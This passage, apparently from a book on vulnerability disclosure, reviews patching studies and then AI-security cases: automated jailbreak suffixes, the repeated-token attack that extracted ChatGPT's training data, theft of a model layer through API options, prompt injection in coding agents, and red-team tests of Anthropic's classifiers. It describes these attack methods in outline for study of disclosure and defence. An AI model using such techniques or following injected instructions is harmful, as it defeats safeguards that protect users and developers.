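If nobody ever publishes the flaw, the vendor patches it on day 120, when waiting another day would save it $250, exactly its share of that day's losses. With a 60-day deadline, it patches on day 60, because waiting one more day would save about $1,000 but cost the vendor $2,250, a quarter of that day's $9,000 in losses. Day 60 is also the best date for society. Publishing at once brings the patch forward to day 40, but customers are under heavy attack for all 40 days, and the total cost is three times as high as if the flaw had stayed secret. In this example, the vendor would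 choose to miss a deadline of less than 40 days, and a deadline of more than 120 days would have no effect.

No coordinator knows these numbers for a real flaw, so the model can't show whether 45 days is better than 90. It does explain why supporters of instant publication and of unlimited secrecy can both be wrong. Its results depend heavily on how much publication raises the daily loss. If criminals are already using the flaw everywhere, publishing it does customers little extra harm, but in the model it also puts little extra pressure on the vendor. Outside the model, publication might still put pressure on the vendor by raising λ, because customers who have heard about a flaw know whom to blame.

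The simple version also assumes that patches work and that customers install them immediately. According to *Merchants of Vulnerabilities* (2024), a later model of programmes that pay for reports of flaws, the 2008 version allowed for poor patches, customers who don't install them, and workarounds. For example, publishing before the patch does less harm if customers can protect themselves by switching off one component.

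### A rate nearly two and a half times as high

The model assumes that vendors respond to publication. Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2006), in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patching Behavior*, tested this with records from CERT/CC and from SecurityFocus, the company that ran Bugtraq. They found that disclosure made vendors 137 percent more likely to patch, and that instant disclosure brought patches forward by almost 29 days. The journal version, *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010), reports that disclosure made a patch nearly two and a half times as likely at any moment, which fits the earlier figure (137 percent more is 2.37 times as much). A second, publicly available data set gave consistent results. *The Sound of Silence* (2020), a study of how open-source projects quietly add security fixes, gives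 the time saved as 35 days, a figure that probably comes from another version of Arora and colleagues' work.

"137 percent more likely to patch" refers to the hazard rate, the chance that a vendor releases a patch on a given day if it hasn't already done so. If that chance were one in 60 every day for a secret flaw, the average wait would be 60 days. If publication multiplied the rate by 2.37, the chance would rise to about 4 percent a day and the average wait would fall to about 25 days. After 45 days, about 47 percent of the secret flaws would still lack a patch, compared with about 17 percent of the public ones. Given enough time, vendors would patch nearly all the flaws in both groups, so the figure doesn't mean that they eventually patch more than twice as many flaws.

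The number of days saved depends on how slow the vendor already was. At a constant rate, the same multiplier saves 35 days if the average wait was 60, and 29 if it was 50. A vendor that already patches in ten days could save only about six. The study's records come from the early 2000s, so its estimate in days shouldn't be applied to a vendor that now has a large response team.

Comparing average waits for a patch would wrongly suggest that publication delays patches, because the slow cases collect in the public group. A flaw that the vendor fixes ten days after a private report has no time to become public without a patch, but one still open on day 45 becomes public under CERT/CC's rule. A hazard model can avoid this by comparing flaws day by day. For example, among flaws still open on day 50, it compares the share of public flaws patched that day with the share of secret ones. It can also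 include flaws that were still unpatched when the study ended, which researchers would otherwise have to drop.

Arora and colleagues also found that vendors patched severe flaws faster and that open-source projects were quicker than companies selling closed software. Vendors responded faster to flaws that CERT/CC had handled, perhaps because it had good contacts at these companies and gave them useful analysis. If so, a finder who posted straight to Bugtraq gained speed from publicity but lost some of it by bypassing CERT/CC.

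A statistical model cannot easily correct for finders' choices about when to publish. If they mostly publish when a vendor ignores them, the public group contains many vendors that are slow to patch, and the true effect of publication is larger than the estimate. But if details tend to come out when a patch is almost finished, the estimate is too high because it includes patches that were coming anyway. Sun's 1998 patch for the Solaris flaws may have been one of these.

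The study may also miss much of the effect of threatening to publish, because it measures what happens once a flaw is public. A vendor that rushes out a patch on day 44 to beat CERT/CC's deadline appears in the records as having fixed a secret flaw. In the model of Arora, Telang and Xu, a well-chosen deadline often leads vendors to patch before publication.

### A second look at the data

Derek Jones, who writes about software engineering statistics, reanalysed the study's available data in *Does public disclosure of vulnerabilities improve vendor response?* (Shape of Code, 2016). He describes the data as records from the US National Vulnerability Database for 2001 to 2003, so he may have used the second data set rather than the one from CERT/CC and SecurityFocus. He first drew survival curves, which show the share of flaws still unpatched after a given number of days. Publicly disclosed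 flaws stayed unpatched longer than those that only the vendor knew about.

Jones suggests that finders tend to report the most dangerous flaws privately and that vendors fix these first. The sorting described above, in which flaws that are fixed quickly never have time to become public, could produce the same curves. Even if either explanation is right, publication could still speed up the patch for any given flaw.

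He then fitted a hazard model that controls for severity, year, vendor size and whether the software was open source. He concluded that patches for privately reported flaws took 35 percent longer to appear, or 63 percent longer in a revised version, but he seems to have read the result backwards. In this kind of model, a positive coefficient normally means that patches come sooner, and his combined coefficient for private reports is positive. On the usual reading, the first model implies that vendors patched privately reported flaws at a rate about 35 percent higher than public ones. That agrees with his survival curves and contradicts Arora and colleagues.

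The average also hides a large change between years. The table below applies Jones's coefficients to a flaw of average severity, with the patching rate for public flaws in 2001 set to 1.

| How the vendor learned of the flaw | 2001 | 2002 | 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public disclosure | 1.0 | 1.8 | 2.8 |
| Private report | 2.8 | 2.4 | 2.0 |

By 2003 vendors were patching public flaws at nearly three times the 2001 rate, and about 40 percent faster than privately reported ones. Jones's figures agree in direction with the published study only for that year. Perhaps the worms of 2001 and early 2003 led vendors to treat public flaws as emergencies.

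But the figures are too rough to support much of an explanation. Jones calls the quality of his model very poor, since it accounts for only about 15 percent of the variation, and he gives no margins of error for his averages. Arora and colleagues checked their result against a second data set, so their estimate deserves more trust. It would still be unwise to treat 2.37 as a constant, because a different model of closely related records can reverse the direction of the effect.

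### How fast vendors patched in later years

A simpler count from the same period supports publication. In January 2006 Krebs, a Washington Post reporter, calculated how long Microsoft had taken to fix critical flaws. When the company learned of a flaw through full disclosure, it took an average of 71 days in 2003, 55 in 2004 and 46 in 2005. Microsoft staff checked his data. MCPmag's *Microsoft's Rushed Full Disclosure Patches Found Just as Effective* (2006) adds that the company appeared to be much slower when it heard about a flaw privately. If the title is right, Microsoft's rushed patches were no less effective.

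These averages come from very few flaws. Microsoft learned of at least eight critical ones through full disclosure in 2003 and half as many in 2005, so one difficult bug could change the figure for a year. A company might also work first on published flaws, which attackers can read about, and let privately reported ones wait. Publication would then look effective partly because it delayed the other fixes, and the gain for customers as a whole would be smaller than the difference between the two groups.

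Flaws reported privately could wait a long time for a fix. CERIAS's *The Vulnerability Protection Racket*, a post from a security research centre at Purdue University, gives figures from August 2006 for the Zero Day Initiative, which collects flaws from independent researchers. It had 61 flaws waiting for a fix, 56 of them of high severity, and they had waited 122 days on average. A list like this overstates the typical delay, because flaws that vendors fix within a week are rarely on it at any given time. But the average also understates how long these 61 flaws would wait in total, since none had been fixed yet.

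Over the next few years, fixing a flaw before disclosure became normal. *The Sound of Silence* reviews a large analysis which found that, from 2008, vendors had fixed 80 percent of flaws before disclosure. It also describes a study by Li and Paxson, who matched 3,094 flaws to code changes in open-source projects and found that programmers had made 70 percent of the security fixes before public disclosure. Publication could not have sped up fixes that had already been made, though an agreed disclosure date or a deadline may have done so.

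Patching a flaw in open-source software before disclosing it is risky because anyone can read the changed code and work out what was wrong, perhaps long before the project warns its users. *Detecting Protracted Vulnerabilities in Open Source Projects* (2026) covers flaws that took unusually long to resolve. One group of these became public on average 756 days after the patch. Another six became public first, and their patches followed on average 125 days later, with a median of 63. These flaws aren't typical, but the six show that some open-source projects take months to fix a flaw that is already public.

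*Discovery of Timeline and Crowd Reaction of Software Vulnerability Disclosures* (2024) reconstructs the order of events from public reports. Vendors that released a fix first disclosed the flaw about 17 days later on average, while those that disclosed first took about 40 days to release a fix. A vendor may warn its customers early because the flaw is hard to fix, so the longer gap doesn't show that disclosure slowed the repair.

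None of this replaces the estimate of Arora and colleagues, and *Merchants of Vulnerabilities* still uses their 2010 result as its evidence that disclosure hastens patching. A new estimate would need the date the vendor was told about each flaw, which open records often lack. *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* (2026) collects machine-readable evidence on 3,756 exploited flaws, but no entry records when the vendor received or acknowledged a report. Only 590 entries have a patch date, and 532 of those dates come from Red Hat and Microsoft. For 2,401 of the flaws, the recorded attack date is the day someone added the flaw to a catalogue, which may be well after the first attack.

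### Does publication bring more attacks?

In the model, publication hurts customers because it raises the number of attacks. Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2004) studied both attackers and vendors in *Impact of Vulnerability Disclosure and Patch Availability*. They found that vendors responded quickly to instant disclosure, but that it also increased the frequency of attacks, which then declined over time. These findings support both Schneier's argument that disclosure pushes vendors to act and Culp's argument that it helps attackers.

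Later work supports this. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) summarises two further studies. A 2006 study found that attacks rise in the short run both after disclosure and after the release of a patch. A 2015 study by Mitra and Ransbotham found that these events make attacks happen earlier in the life of a flaw. Earlier attacks do more damage because fewer customers have installed the fix by then. The rise in attacks after a patch also supports Maiffret's point that attackers study patches.

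Customers' losses before a patch are the daily loss multiplied by the number of days they wait. If the patching rate is constant and publication multiplies it by 2.37, the average wait is divided by 2.37. Publishing at once therefore reduces these losses only if it makes the daily loss less than 2.37 times as large. If Schneier was right about how sharply an easy tool raises the danger, posting one before there is a patch would raise the daily loss by much more than that, unless criminals already have something similar. Publishing only a description of an obscure flaw might raise it by less.

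Most published flaws attract little interest. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* studies Project Glasswing, in which companies used Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview model to find flaws. Attackers did not have the model, but they could see every flaw the companies published. In the groups of flaws the study compares, only about 2 to 5 percent had public exploit code by 28 October 2026. The study counts exploit code and actual attacks separately, since attackers never use much of the public code and many attacks rely on unpublished code. It includes a flaw only if enough time has passed to observe it for the whole period being measured, because otherwise a flaw from last week would count as harmless when nobody had yet had time to attack it.

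An average over thousands of flaws is therefore a poor guide to the few that cause most of the trouble. Even if Arora and colleagues are right that attacks usually decline after a while, a single flaw could still lead to another Code Red. For a finder deciding whether to publish a flaw, its likely use matters far more than the average.

### Share prices and better software

For publishing flaws to lead to safer software as well as quick patches, managers needed a reason to pay for safer software. Telang and Wattal checked whether the stock market gave them one. They collected 146 announcements of flaws in the products of 18 listed companies between January 1999 and May 2004, from newspapers, news agencies, the technology site News.com and CERT's advisories.

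For each announcement they calculated an abnormal return, the part of the day's price change that the wider market doesn't explain:

AR = R − (α + βRₘ)

Here R is the change in the vendor's share price and Rₘ is the change in the NASDAQ index on the same day. Telang and Wattal estimated α and β, which describe how the share normally moves with the index, from 160 trading days that ended 16 days before the announcement. If a share normally moves one for one with the index and falls 2 percent on a day when the index falls 1.4 percent, its abnormal return is −0.6 percent.

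On average, vendors lost 0.63 percent of their market value, or about $860 million, on the day of the announcement. Chance alone would rarely produce a fall of that size. It is less clear that the loss lasted, because the average loss over the first 11 days was 0.8 percent, and share prices move so much in that time that this could easily be chance. Microsoft made up 46 percent of the sample, and its shares fell by only 0.28 percent on average, which could also be chance. The study therefore gives little support to the idea that investors forced Microsoft to change.

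Vendors lost more market value when they had no patch ready, which gave them a good reason to want one before publication. The difference was 0.83 percentage points after accounting for severity and other features. The paper's tables give the share of announcements with a patch ready as 24 percent, while its text gives almost 76 percent. The text must be right, because only that split reproduces the overall average of −0.63. Losses did not clearly differ by whether an outsider or the vendor had found the flaw, or by whether an exploit was already public.

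Investors reacted most strongly in the year after 11 September 2001, when vendors' share prices fell about two percentage points more after an announcement than in 2003 and 2004. Gates sent his memo during that year, which suggests a possible link, but the year had only 19 announcements and investors were nervous about security of every kind.

Telang and Wattal regard their estimate as a minimum, because some flaws had already appeared on lists such as Bugtraq and their later announcement surprised nobody. But the estimate is probably too high for most flaws, since the sample consists of flaws that reached the news or a CERT advisory. Telang and Wattal also conclude that a vendor might do best to keep quiet about a flaw, fix it in a service pack, and announce the flaw only if somebody else already has. The fall in share price therefore gives vendors a reason to conceal flaws as well as a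 reason to make safer software.

The law can raise λ as well. In *Patch Release Behaviors of Software Vendors in Response to Vulnerabilities*, Temizkan, Kumar and colleagues (2012) found that vendors patched faster under legislative pressure, and that they fixed flaws that exposed or altered data faster than flaws that only made a system unavailable. Investors made a similar distinction in Telang and Wattal's sample, where flaws that could only disrupt a service cost vendors about three quarters of a percentage point less. Vendors may hurry to fix the flaws that are likely to cost them more, as the model assumes, but these flaws are often worse for customers too.

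All the patching studies follow individual flaws from a report or publication to a fix. A vendor that fixed every bug within a day would do very well in them even if it kept writing careless code, and it would get no credit for removing bugs before release, because those bugs have no patch date. The records from 2001 to 2003 also cover the years when Microsoft was setting up its security programmes, so some of the faster patching may be a result of those programmes rather than evidence of what caused them.

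## Published attacks on language models and what developers changed

Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on their developers' servers, so a change there protects every user at once without anyone installing a patch. But the change often blocks only the published prompt and doesn't fix the underlying weakness. This would be like the vendor in the clinics example stopping patients from typing 1042 but still letting them type 1043.

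### Automated jailbreaks, July 2023

ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and for months users bypassed its safeguards with hand-written prompts. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 27 July 2023) showed that a program could find strings of text that made many chatbots answer forbidden requests. When the researchers tried several strings for each request, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 answered 87 percent of their test requests and GPT-4 answered about half.

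The strings rarely worked on Claude 2, then Anthropic's newest model, but this was weak evidence that its safeguards were better. Zou and colleagues had developed the strings on small open models, some of them trained on ChatGPT's answers, so the strings may have worked best on the models behind ChatGPT. One member of the team also spent up to 30 seconds rephrasing each request that had failed on GPT-3.5, and nearly all of them then succeeded.

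Zou and colleagues told OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic about their methods before publishing them. But Metz (2023) reported in the New York Times that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had learned of the methods only earlier that week, which was less notice than eEye gave Microsoft in 1999. The companies didn't complain about the short notice in Metz's article, and OpenAI thanked the researchers. A longer embargo would probably have achieved little, because nobody knew how to repair the underlying weakness.

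Accounts differ on how much the researchers held back. According to Discover Magazine's *Adversarial Attack Makes ChatGPT Produce Objectionable Content*, they revealed only parts of the strings, whereas Metz wrote that they had revealed some strings and withheld others, and he printed one. The difference hardly mattered, because the researchers also released the program that produced the strings. They argued that any determined team could have found the method, and that publishing it did little extra harm while hand-written jailbreaks were already easy to find. They expected the risks to grow as people let language models act autonomously, so by their reasoning the case for publishing everything would weaken over time.

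The companies responded quickly. Knight (2023) reported in Wired that each had blocked the exploits in the paper, but none could block such attacks in general. Zico Kolter, one of the researchers, sent Knight new strings that worked on both ChatGPT and Google's Bard. "We have thousands of these," he said. In December, he was still willing to try a live demonstration on GPT-3.5, though in the recorded talk *Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023) he called this a very unwise decision and joked about checking the audience for anybody furiously writing an update.

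Kolter compared the attack to a buffer overflow, the kind of flaw behind Code Red. The comparison is useful but understates the developers' difficulty. Each buffer overflow is a separate mistake with its own patch, and programmers also have tools that find or contain many of them at once. In 2023 AI developers had no single mistake to patch and no tool that reliably protected a model against the whole class of attacks. Researchers had spent nearly a decade on similar attacks against image recognition without finding a practical solution. Zou and colleagues noted that the best defences there were slow, made the systems less accurate and usually stopped only a narrow set of attacks.

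### Training data from ChatGPT, November 2023

Four months later, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues reported in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023) that an odd prompt could make ChatGPT print passages it had memorised from its training data. This was a privacy flaw rather than a jailbreak in the usual sense. They extracted more than 10,000 passages for about $200, and about 17 percent of the outputs they checked for personal details contained memorised ones, such as phone numbers and e-mail addresses.

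Milad Nasr and colleagues followed the customs of software security much more closely than Zou and colleagues had. According to their blog post, *Extracting Training Data from ChatGPT* (2023), Nasr noticed ChatGPT's strange behaviour on 11 July, and the team recognised the output as training data on 31 July. They sent OpenAI a draft on 30 August, waited 90 days, and published on 28 November. Most of the team worked at Google DeepMind, and Google's Project Zero also gives vendors 90 days.

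In early August, several other people independently found the same prompt and discussed it in public, but they didn't realise that the model was repeating its training data. The embargo therefore mainly protected the explanation, which anyone could have worked out by comparing the odd output with text on the web.

OpenAI responded with a filter that refused prompts repeating a single token, a word or piece of a word that a language model handles as one unit. After the paper came out, 404 Media's *Asking ChatGPT to Repeat Words ‘Forever’ Is Now a Terms of Service Violation* reported that ChatGPT flagged the published request as a breach of OpenAI's rules. It isn't clear whether the embargo or the publication led OpenAI to add the filter. Breitenbach and Wood (2024), two security engineers at Dropbox, wrote in *Bye Bye Bye* that OpenAI introduced it after the paper, but elsewhere in the piece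 that it was working by the time the paper appeared. Nasr and colleagues thanked OpenAI for helping to mitigate the flaw, which suggests that some of the work came before publication.

Nasr and colleagues had warned that a filter like this would not be enough. They distinguished the exploit, their prompt, from the vulnerability, which was that ChatGPT had memorised so much text and could be made to abandon its usual chatbot behaviour. They compared a filter on repeated words to a firewall that drops any request containing a particular database command, which stops one attack but leaves the program behind it still accepting unchecked input. A proper repair would mean training a model that memorises less, and even that was uncertain. Removing duplicate passages from the training data, an obvious remedy, had only slightly reduced the amount of text they could extract from one family of open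 models.

In January 2024, weeks later, Dropbox engineers found that the filter missed repeated phrases of more than one token, which could still make both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 produce training data. They reported this on 24 January, and OpenAI asked for 90 days before disclosure. It had blocked the longer phrases by 29 January and let Dropbox publish on 19 March. The wider filter blocked more prompts but still worked by recognising repetition, so the memorised text stayed in the model.

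This episode suggests one way publication can help without putting pressure on developers. Dropbox had noticed in April 2023 that repeated text made ChatGPT behave strangely, but had taken the output for hallucinations, false statements that chatbots make up. The paper by Nasr and colleagues explained what the output was, and Dropbox could then report a more serious flaw. The second fix followed a private report and took at most five days. Dropbox was also paying OpenAI to power some of its products, which may have helped, although OpenAI has never given that as a reason.

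### Part of a production model, March 2024

The next case came closest to an ordinary software repair. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) recovered the last layer of two small OpenAI models for less than $20 by sending questions through the API, the interface that connects programmers' own software to a model. This layer is the table of numbers that turns a model's internal state into a score for each possible next token. It is a small part of the model, but it reveals the model's width (how many numbers make up its internal state), which OpenAI and Google kept secret for their newer models.

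In a blog post also called *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), the team wrote that it had first thought of the method in 2020 and realised only in October 2023 that it would work on commercial models. In December it told every service it knew to be vulnerable, and some others that might be vulnerable to variants of the attack. The team asked OpenAI's permission before taking anything from the company's models, deleted the data afterwards, and agreed not to publish the size of GPT-3.5. Google changed its interface after about 90 days, and OpenAI changed its own on 3 March 2024.

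OpenAI and Google limited customers' ability to combine two options, one that reported the probabilities of possible next tokens and one that let customers adjust them. The attack remained possible but became much more expensive, as did other attacks that needed both options. Anthropic had never offered the adjustment and was never vulnerable. OpenAI and Google gave up some convenience to reduce the attack surface, as Microsoft did in 2003 when it stopped installing its web server by default.

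This case differed from the earlier ones mostly in where the flaw was. Zou and colleagues exploited a weakness spread through the model's training, whereas Carlini and colleagues relied on a feature of the conventional software around the model. A programmer can restrict such a feature in an afternoon, even if the decision to do so takes months.

OpenAI and Google also had an unusually direct interest in fixing this flaw. Vendors usually bear only a share of the losses from a flaw, but a company bears nearly all of them when somebody copies its secret model. A successful jailbreak mainly threatens other people. One would expect developers to work harder on flaws that let people copy their models than on jailbreaks, although in this case they still took roughly the full 90 days.

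These researchers had closer ties to developers than the L0pht had to software vendors. Many of those who worked on both extraction papers were at Google DeepMind, and one member of the 2024 team was at OpenAI, so they could expect somebody to read their e-mails. Their experience is weak evidence of how developers would treat a stranger with the same finding, and it doesn't show how much of the response was due to the deadline and how much to good contacts.

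### The Month of AI Bugs, August 2025

In August 2025 the security researcher Johann Rehberger published flaws in AI products almost every day on his blog, Embrace The Red. He called the series the Month of AI Bugs, following a custom that began with a Month of Browser Bugs in 2006. Most of the products were coding agents, AI systems that read a programmer's files, edit code and run commands. Many of the flaws involved prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a file or web page and the agent follows them as though they came from its user. The agent might then run the attacker's commands or send out the programmer's passwords.

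Rehberger had generally told the vendors before he published, often months earlier, although the pace made it look like full disclosure. By the time he published, at least five vendors, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon, Cursor and Sourcegraph, had fixed serious flaws he had reported in their coding tools. At least three others had known about flaws for months without fixing them. Cognition, the maker of the agent Devin, acknowledged his report in April but had not fixed the flaws after 120 days. Windsurf acknowledged his report and then stopped answering. The open-source project OpenHands had also left flaws unfixed since the spring.

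The vendors that responded treated the flaws much like any other software bug. Microsoft fixed the one in GitHub Copilot, its coding assistant, on its regular patch day in August, about six weeks after the report, and gave it an entry in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. Anthropic had fixed the one in Claude Code in June. Engineers could limit what the agent could do after reading hidden instructions, so they did not have to make the model immune to them. Claude Code, for instance, began requiring the user's approval before running certain commands that could have sent data out.

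Such a fix closes one route completely, whatever the hidden text says. The agent is still just as likely to follow that text, so an attacker can look for another route, and Rehberger found similar leaks in one product after another. The silence from some vendors was ordinary too, and Antonomasia had described much the same treatment on Bugtraq in 1999. Most of the companies that ignored Rehberger were young, as were many of the vendors Antonomasia described, but Cursor and Sourcegraph were also young and fixed their flaws.

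Rehberger's series can't show how much publication sped up the repairs. Most of the vendors that fixed flaws quickly did so before he posted anything, perhaps because they expected him to publish. As in the older patching studies, the flaws that became public without a patch were the ones vendors were slow to fix.

| Attack | Published | Notice to developers | What they changed | What the change stopped |
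|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zou and colleagues | 27 July 2023 | A few days | Blocked the published strings | Those strings |
| Nasr and colleagues | 28 November 2023 | 90 days | Filtered prompts that repeated one token | The published prompt and close copies |
| Breitenbach and Wood | 19 March 2024 | 55 days | Widened the filter to longer phrases | A wider range of repeated text |
| Carlini and colleagues | March 2024 | About three months | Restricted two options in the interface | Most attacks of this kind, by making them expensive |
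| Rehberger | August 2025 | Often months | At least five vendors fixed serious flaws, at least three had not | One route at a time |

### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

When the paper by Zou and colleagues came out, Somesh Jha, a professor at the University of Wisconsin-Madison who also worked for Google, told Metz that it could force the whole industry to rethink how it built guardrails. The clearest sign of such a rethink came eighteen months later, in January 2025, when Mrinank Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic published "Constitutional Classifiers". The paper described safety classifiers that try to recognise dangerous subject matter however a user phrases the request.

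Anthropic starts with a "constitution", a written list of what is and isn't allowed. For example, recipes for common medicines may be allowed, but not recipes for nerve agents. A language model uses the list to write many example questions and answers of both kinds. Anthropic then translates these into other languages and rewrites some in the style of known jailbreaks. It trains one classifier on the examples to check what users ask and another to check the answer as the model writes it, so that the system can stop the answer partway through. If a new danger appears, Anthropic can change the list and retrain the classifiers without retraining the model itself.

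The company gave two reasons for building the system. A universal jailbreak is especially dangerous because making a weapon takes many steps, and an untrained person would need reliable help with all of them. Anthropic also expected its models to reach a threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy, the rules it had set for itself in 2023. The policy required stronger protection against misuse before the release of any model that might substantially help people with basic scientific training make biological or chemical weapons. Anthropic hoped the classifiers would provide that protection.

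Anthropic paid people to attack an early version of its Constitutional Classifiers, which screen a model's inputs and outputs. Over two months, 183 participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours on it, and none found a single jailbreak that got answers to all ten forbidden questions. But this version refused too many harmless questions and used a lot of computing power. Anthropic then tested a revised version on 10,000 attack prompts written by a model. The attacks succeeded 4.4 percent of the time, compared with 86 percent when the model had no classifiers. The revised version increased refusals of ordinary users' requests by only 0.38 percentage points, but it raised the computing power needed to run the model by almost a quarter.

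In February 2025 Anthropic let the public attack the revised version for a week. Four of the 339 participants got answers to all eight questions, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Anthropic estimated that participants spent 3,700 hours in total, and it paid the winners $55,000.

The 3,000 hours without a universal jailbreak are hard to interpret. If universal jailbreaks turned up at a constant rate, finding none in that time would mean with 95 percent confidence that they took at least 1,000 hours each on average. (With a rate of r per hour, the chance of finding none is e^(−3,000r), which falls below 5 percent when r exceeds about 1 in 1,000.) But the rate varies because people differ enormously in skill. Curious amateurs may achieve less in a thousand hours than one of the few people who are very good at this would in a day.

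Zou and colleagues had been sceptical about filters. They wrote that detectors had "universally failed" to protect image recognition because attackers learned to fool the detector and the system behind it together. They expected this to be about as easy as fooling the system alone. The public test partly supports them, since somebody did fool both, but with Constitutional Classifiers this was clearly harder than fooling the model alone.

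### How long a universal jailbreak takes to find

The best independent measurements come from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, often with their developers' cooperation. Its Frontier AI Trends Report of December 2025 stated that its experts had found universal jailbreaks in every system they had tested. But the time needed to find one for biological misuse rose from about 10 minutes to more than 7 hours between two models released six months apart.

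That figure comes from one pair of unnamed models, so it isn't an industry average. The institute also found that protection varied greatly between developers and between subjects, and that more capable models were not necessarily harder to jailbreak. But its testers presumably became more skilled in those six months, which would make the true improvement larger than the measured one.

Seven hours is still less than a working day, and whether that deters anyone depends partly on how long a jailbreak keeps working. An attacker who takes h hours to find a jailbreak that the developer blocks after d days spends h/d hours for each day of use. That is 20 seconds a day if the jailbreak takes ten minutes to find and lasts a month, but three and a half hours a day if it takes seven hours and lasts two days. The longer time would deter many people, though not a determined group.

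Publishing a jailbreak usually lowers d, but until the developer blocks it, h falls to almost nothing for everybody who reads the post.

A reported jailbreak is more useful the further the developer can generalise from it. Google has argued that its disclosure programme should not accept jailbreaks because fixing them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* (2026), Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that developers can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it, and that some methods block a whole class after a few examples. An experiment by Alwin Peng and colleagues in the 2024 paper *Rapid Response* supports this. They gave a defence one example of each of several jailbreaking strategies and trained it on many automatically generated variations. The success rate fell by a factor of more than 240 for attacks of the same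 kinds, but by a factor of only about 15 for less similar ones. Google is therefore too pessimistic about fixing individual jailbreaks, though its concern is reasonable for those nobody has reported yet.

In January 2026 Anthropic described a second version of its classifiers, which checks each answer together with the question that led to it. Attackers had learned to split or disguise requests so that neither the question nor the answer looked dangerous by itself. The new version added about 1 percent to the cost of running the model and refused about 0.05 percent of ordinary traffic. In 1,700 hours of testing, attackers found one serious weakness and no universal jailbreak.

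In February, the AI Security Institute published an automated method called Boundary Point Jailbreaking, which found universal jailbreaks against Anthropic's earlier classifiers and got past a filter protecting OpenAI's GPT-5. The method has to send a very large number of requests that the safeguards block. Checking each message separately is not enough to stop it, but a company can catch it by watching for accounts with many blocked requests. This makes the method less useful to criminals than its success rate alone would suggest.

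By August 2026 outsiders were still finding universal jailbreaks in leading models. Rich Barton-Cooper, a research manager at the AI safety programme MATS, and Adam Gleave, who runs the testing organisation FAR.AI, write that one got GPT-5.6 Sol, which they call OpenAI's flagship model, to help with cyberattacks. They also cite research by one of them that found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four frontier models by combining simple, publicly available techniques. Both men have an interest in the subject, since they are calling for better ways to report jailbreaks and FAR.AI tests models for developers. But the result agrees with the institute's finding that developers differ greatly. It also means that years of publication had not led every developer to block publicly known techniques.

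### What made the safeguards stronger?

Safeguards have improved most for biological and chemical weapons, where Anthropic and OpenAI had set thresholds, and at a few companies, although everyone had access to the same published attacks. If published jailbreaks were the main cause, safeguards should have improved much more evenly, across most of the subjects people publish jailbreaks about and at most of the companies they embarrass.

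The timing also suggests that developers added these protections in response to what their models could do, more than in response to published jailbreaks. Anthropic first released a model with the full set of protections in May 2025, when it could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 had reached its threshold for weapons-related capabilities. In July, OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as highly capable in biology, also as a precaution, and turned on extra monitoring for that subject. By then people had been publishing jailbreaks for more than two years, and developers had mostly blocked them one by one.

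Anthropic published its policy in September 2023, eight weeks after the paper by Zou and colleagues. It required a sufficiently dangerous model to withstand expert attackers. Anthropic was probably working on the policy before the paper appeared, since eight weeks is a short time to write one. But outsiders had repeatedly shown how easily safeguards failed, which gave companies more reason to demand that kind of test.

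The evidence that outside testing led to particular improvements is stronger for government testers. In September 2025 Anthropic wrote that the British institute and its American counterpart had tested prototypes of its classifiers before release and found a universal jailbreak. The company said it had redesigned part of the system to address the underlying weakness instead of patching that one exploit. No response to a published attack in this section went as far. The testers had early access and help from Anthropic's engineers, which somebody posting on social media does not have. This is Anthropic's own account, and the company has reason to present the partnership favourably, but it also admitted a serious failure.

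Paid testers' attacks on the first classifiers also gave Anthropic many failed and successful attempts, and participants in the later public contest found a universal jailbreak that the company could study. Because these people reported to Anthropic under its terms, the public learned mainly what Anthropic chose to release. A company can use such a test both to improve its product and to advertise it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that developers like to boast about withstanding outside attackers, which gives them a reason both to build stronger safeguards and to play down the jailbreaks that succeed.

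Publication probably mattered most as a source of knowledge. Anthropic used known jailbreak styles to train its classifiers, and testers start from published techniques. The early papers also made it hard to believe that blocking prompts one at a time would ever be enough. But that knowledge alone was not enough to make developers pay for a large security programme, just as it had not been enough for Microsoft before the worms. Anthropic and OpenAI acted as their models approached a level of danger that the companies had defined in advance.

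The companies may not control the timetable when jailbreaks involve cyberattacks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave note that Anthropic keeps jailbreaks about weapons in a closed programme but opened a public channel for cyber jailbreaks in 2026, after one reportedly led the US government to suspend access to its Fable 5 model. They attribute the difference to outside pressure because they don't think the risks differ enough in severity to explain it.

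## The Fable 5 jailbreak report of June 2026

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released one AI model in two versions. Claude Mythos 5 went to a few organisations in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for finding software flaws. Claude Fable 5 went to the public, with safety classifiers trained to block dangerous hacking requests. Three days later the US government barred foreigners from both versions, apparently because of a report describing a way round Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic then switched both off for all customers.

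### The order of 12 June

The order reached Anthropic at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon. The government relied on export controls, which limit the technology foreigners may receive. It applied them to every foreign national inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out that officials did not order a general shutdown. Anthropic shut everyone out because it could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time.

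Export controls were poorly suited to the problem. If the bypass was dangerous, an American criminal could use it as easily as a foreign one, but the order did not apply to him. As written, the order also barred the British government testers who had looked for jailbreaks in Fable 5 before its release. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a briefing from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, calls the order an escalation in the use of export controls on advanced AI. Officials may have used export controls because they had no law better suited to recalling a model.

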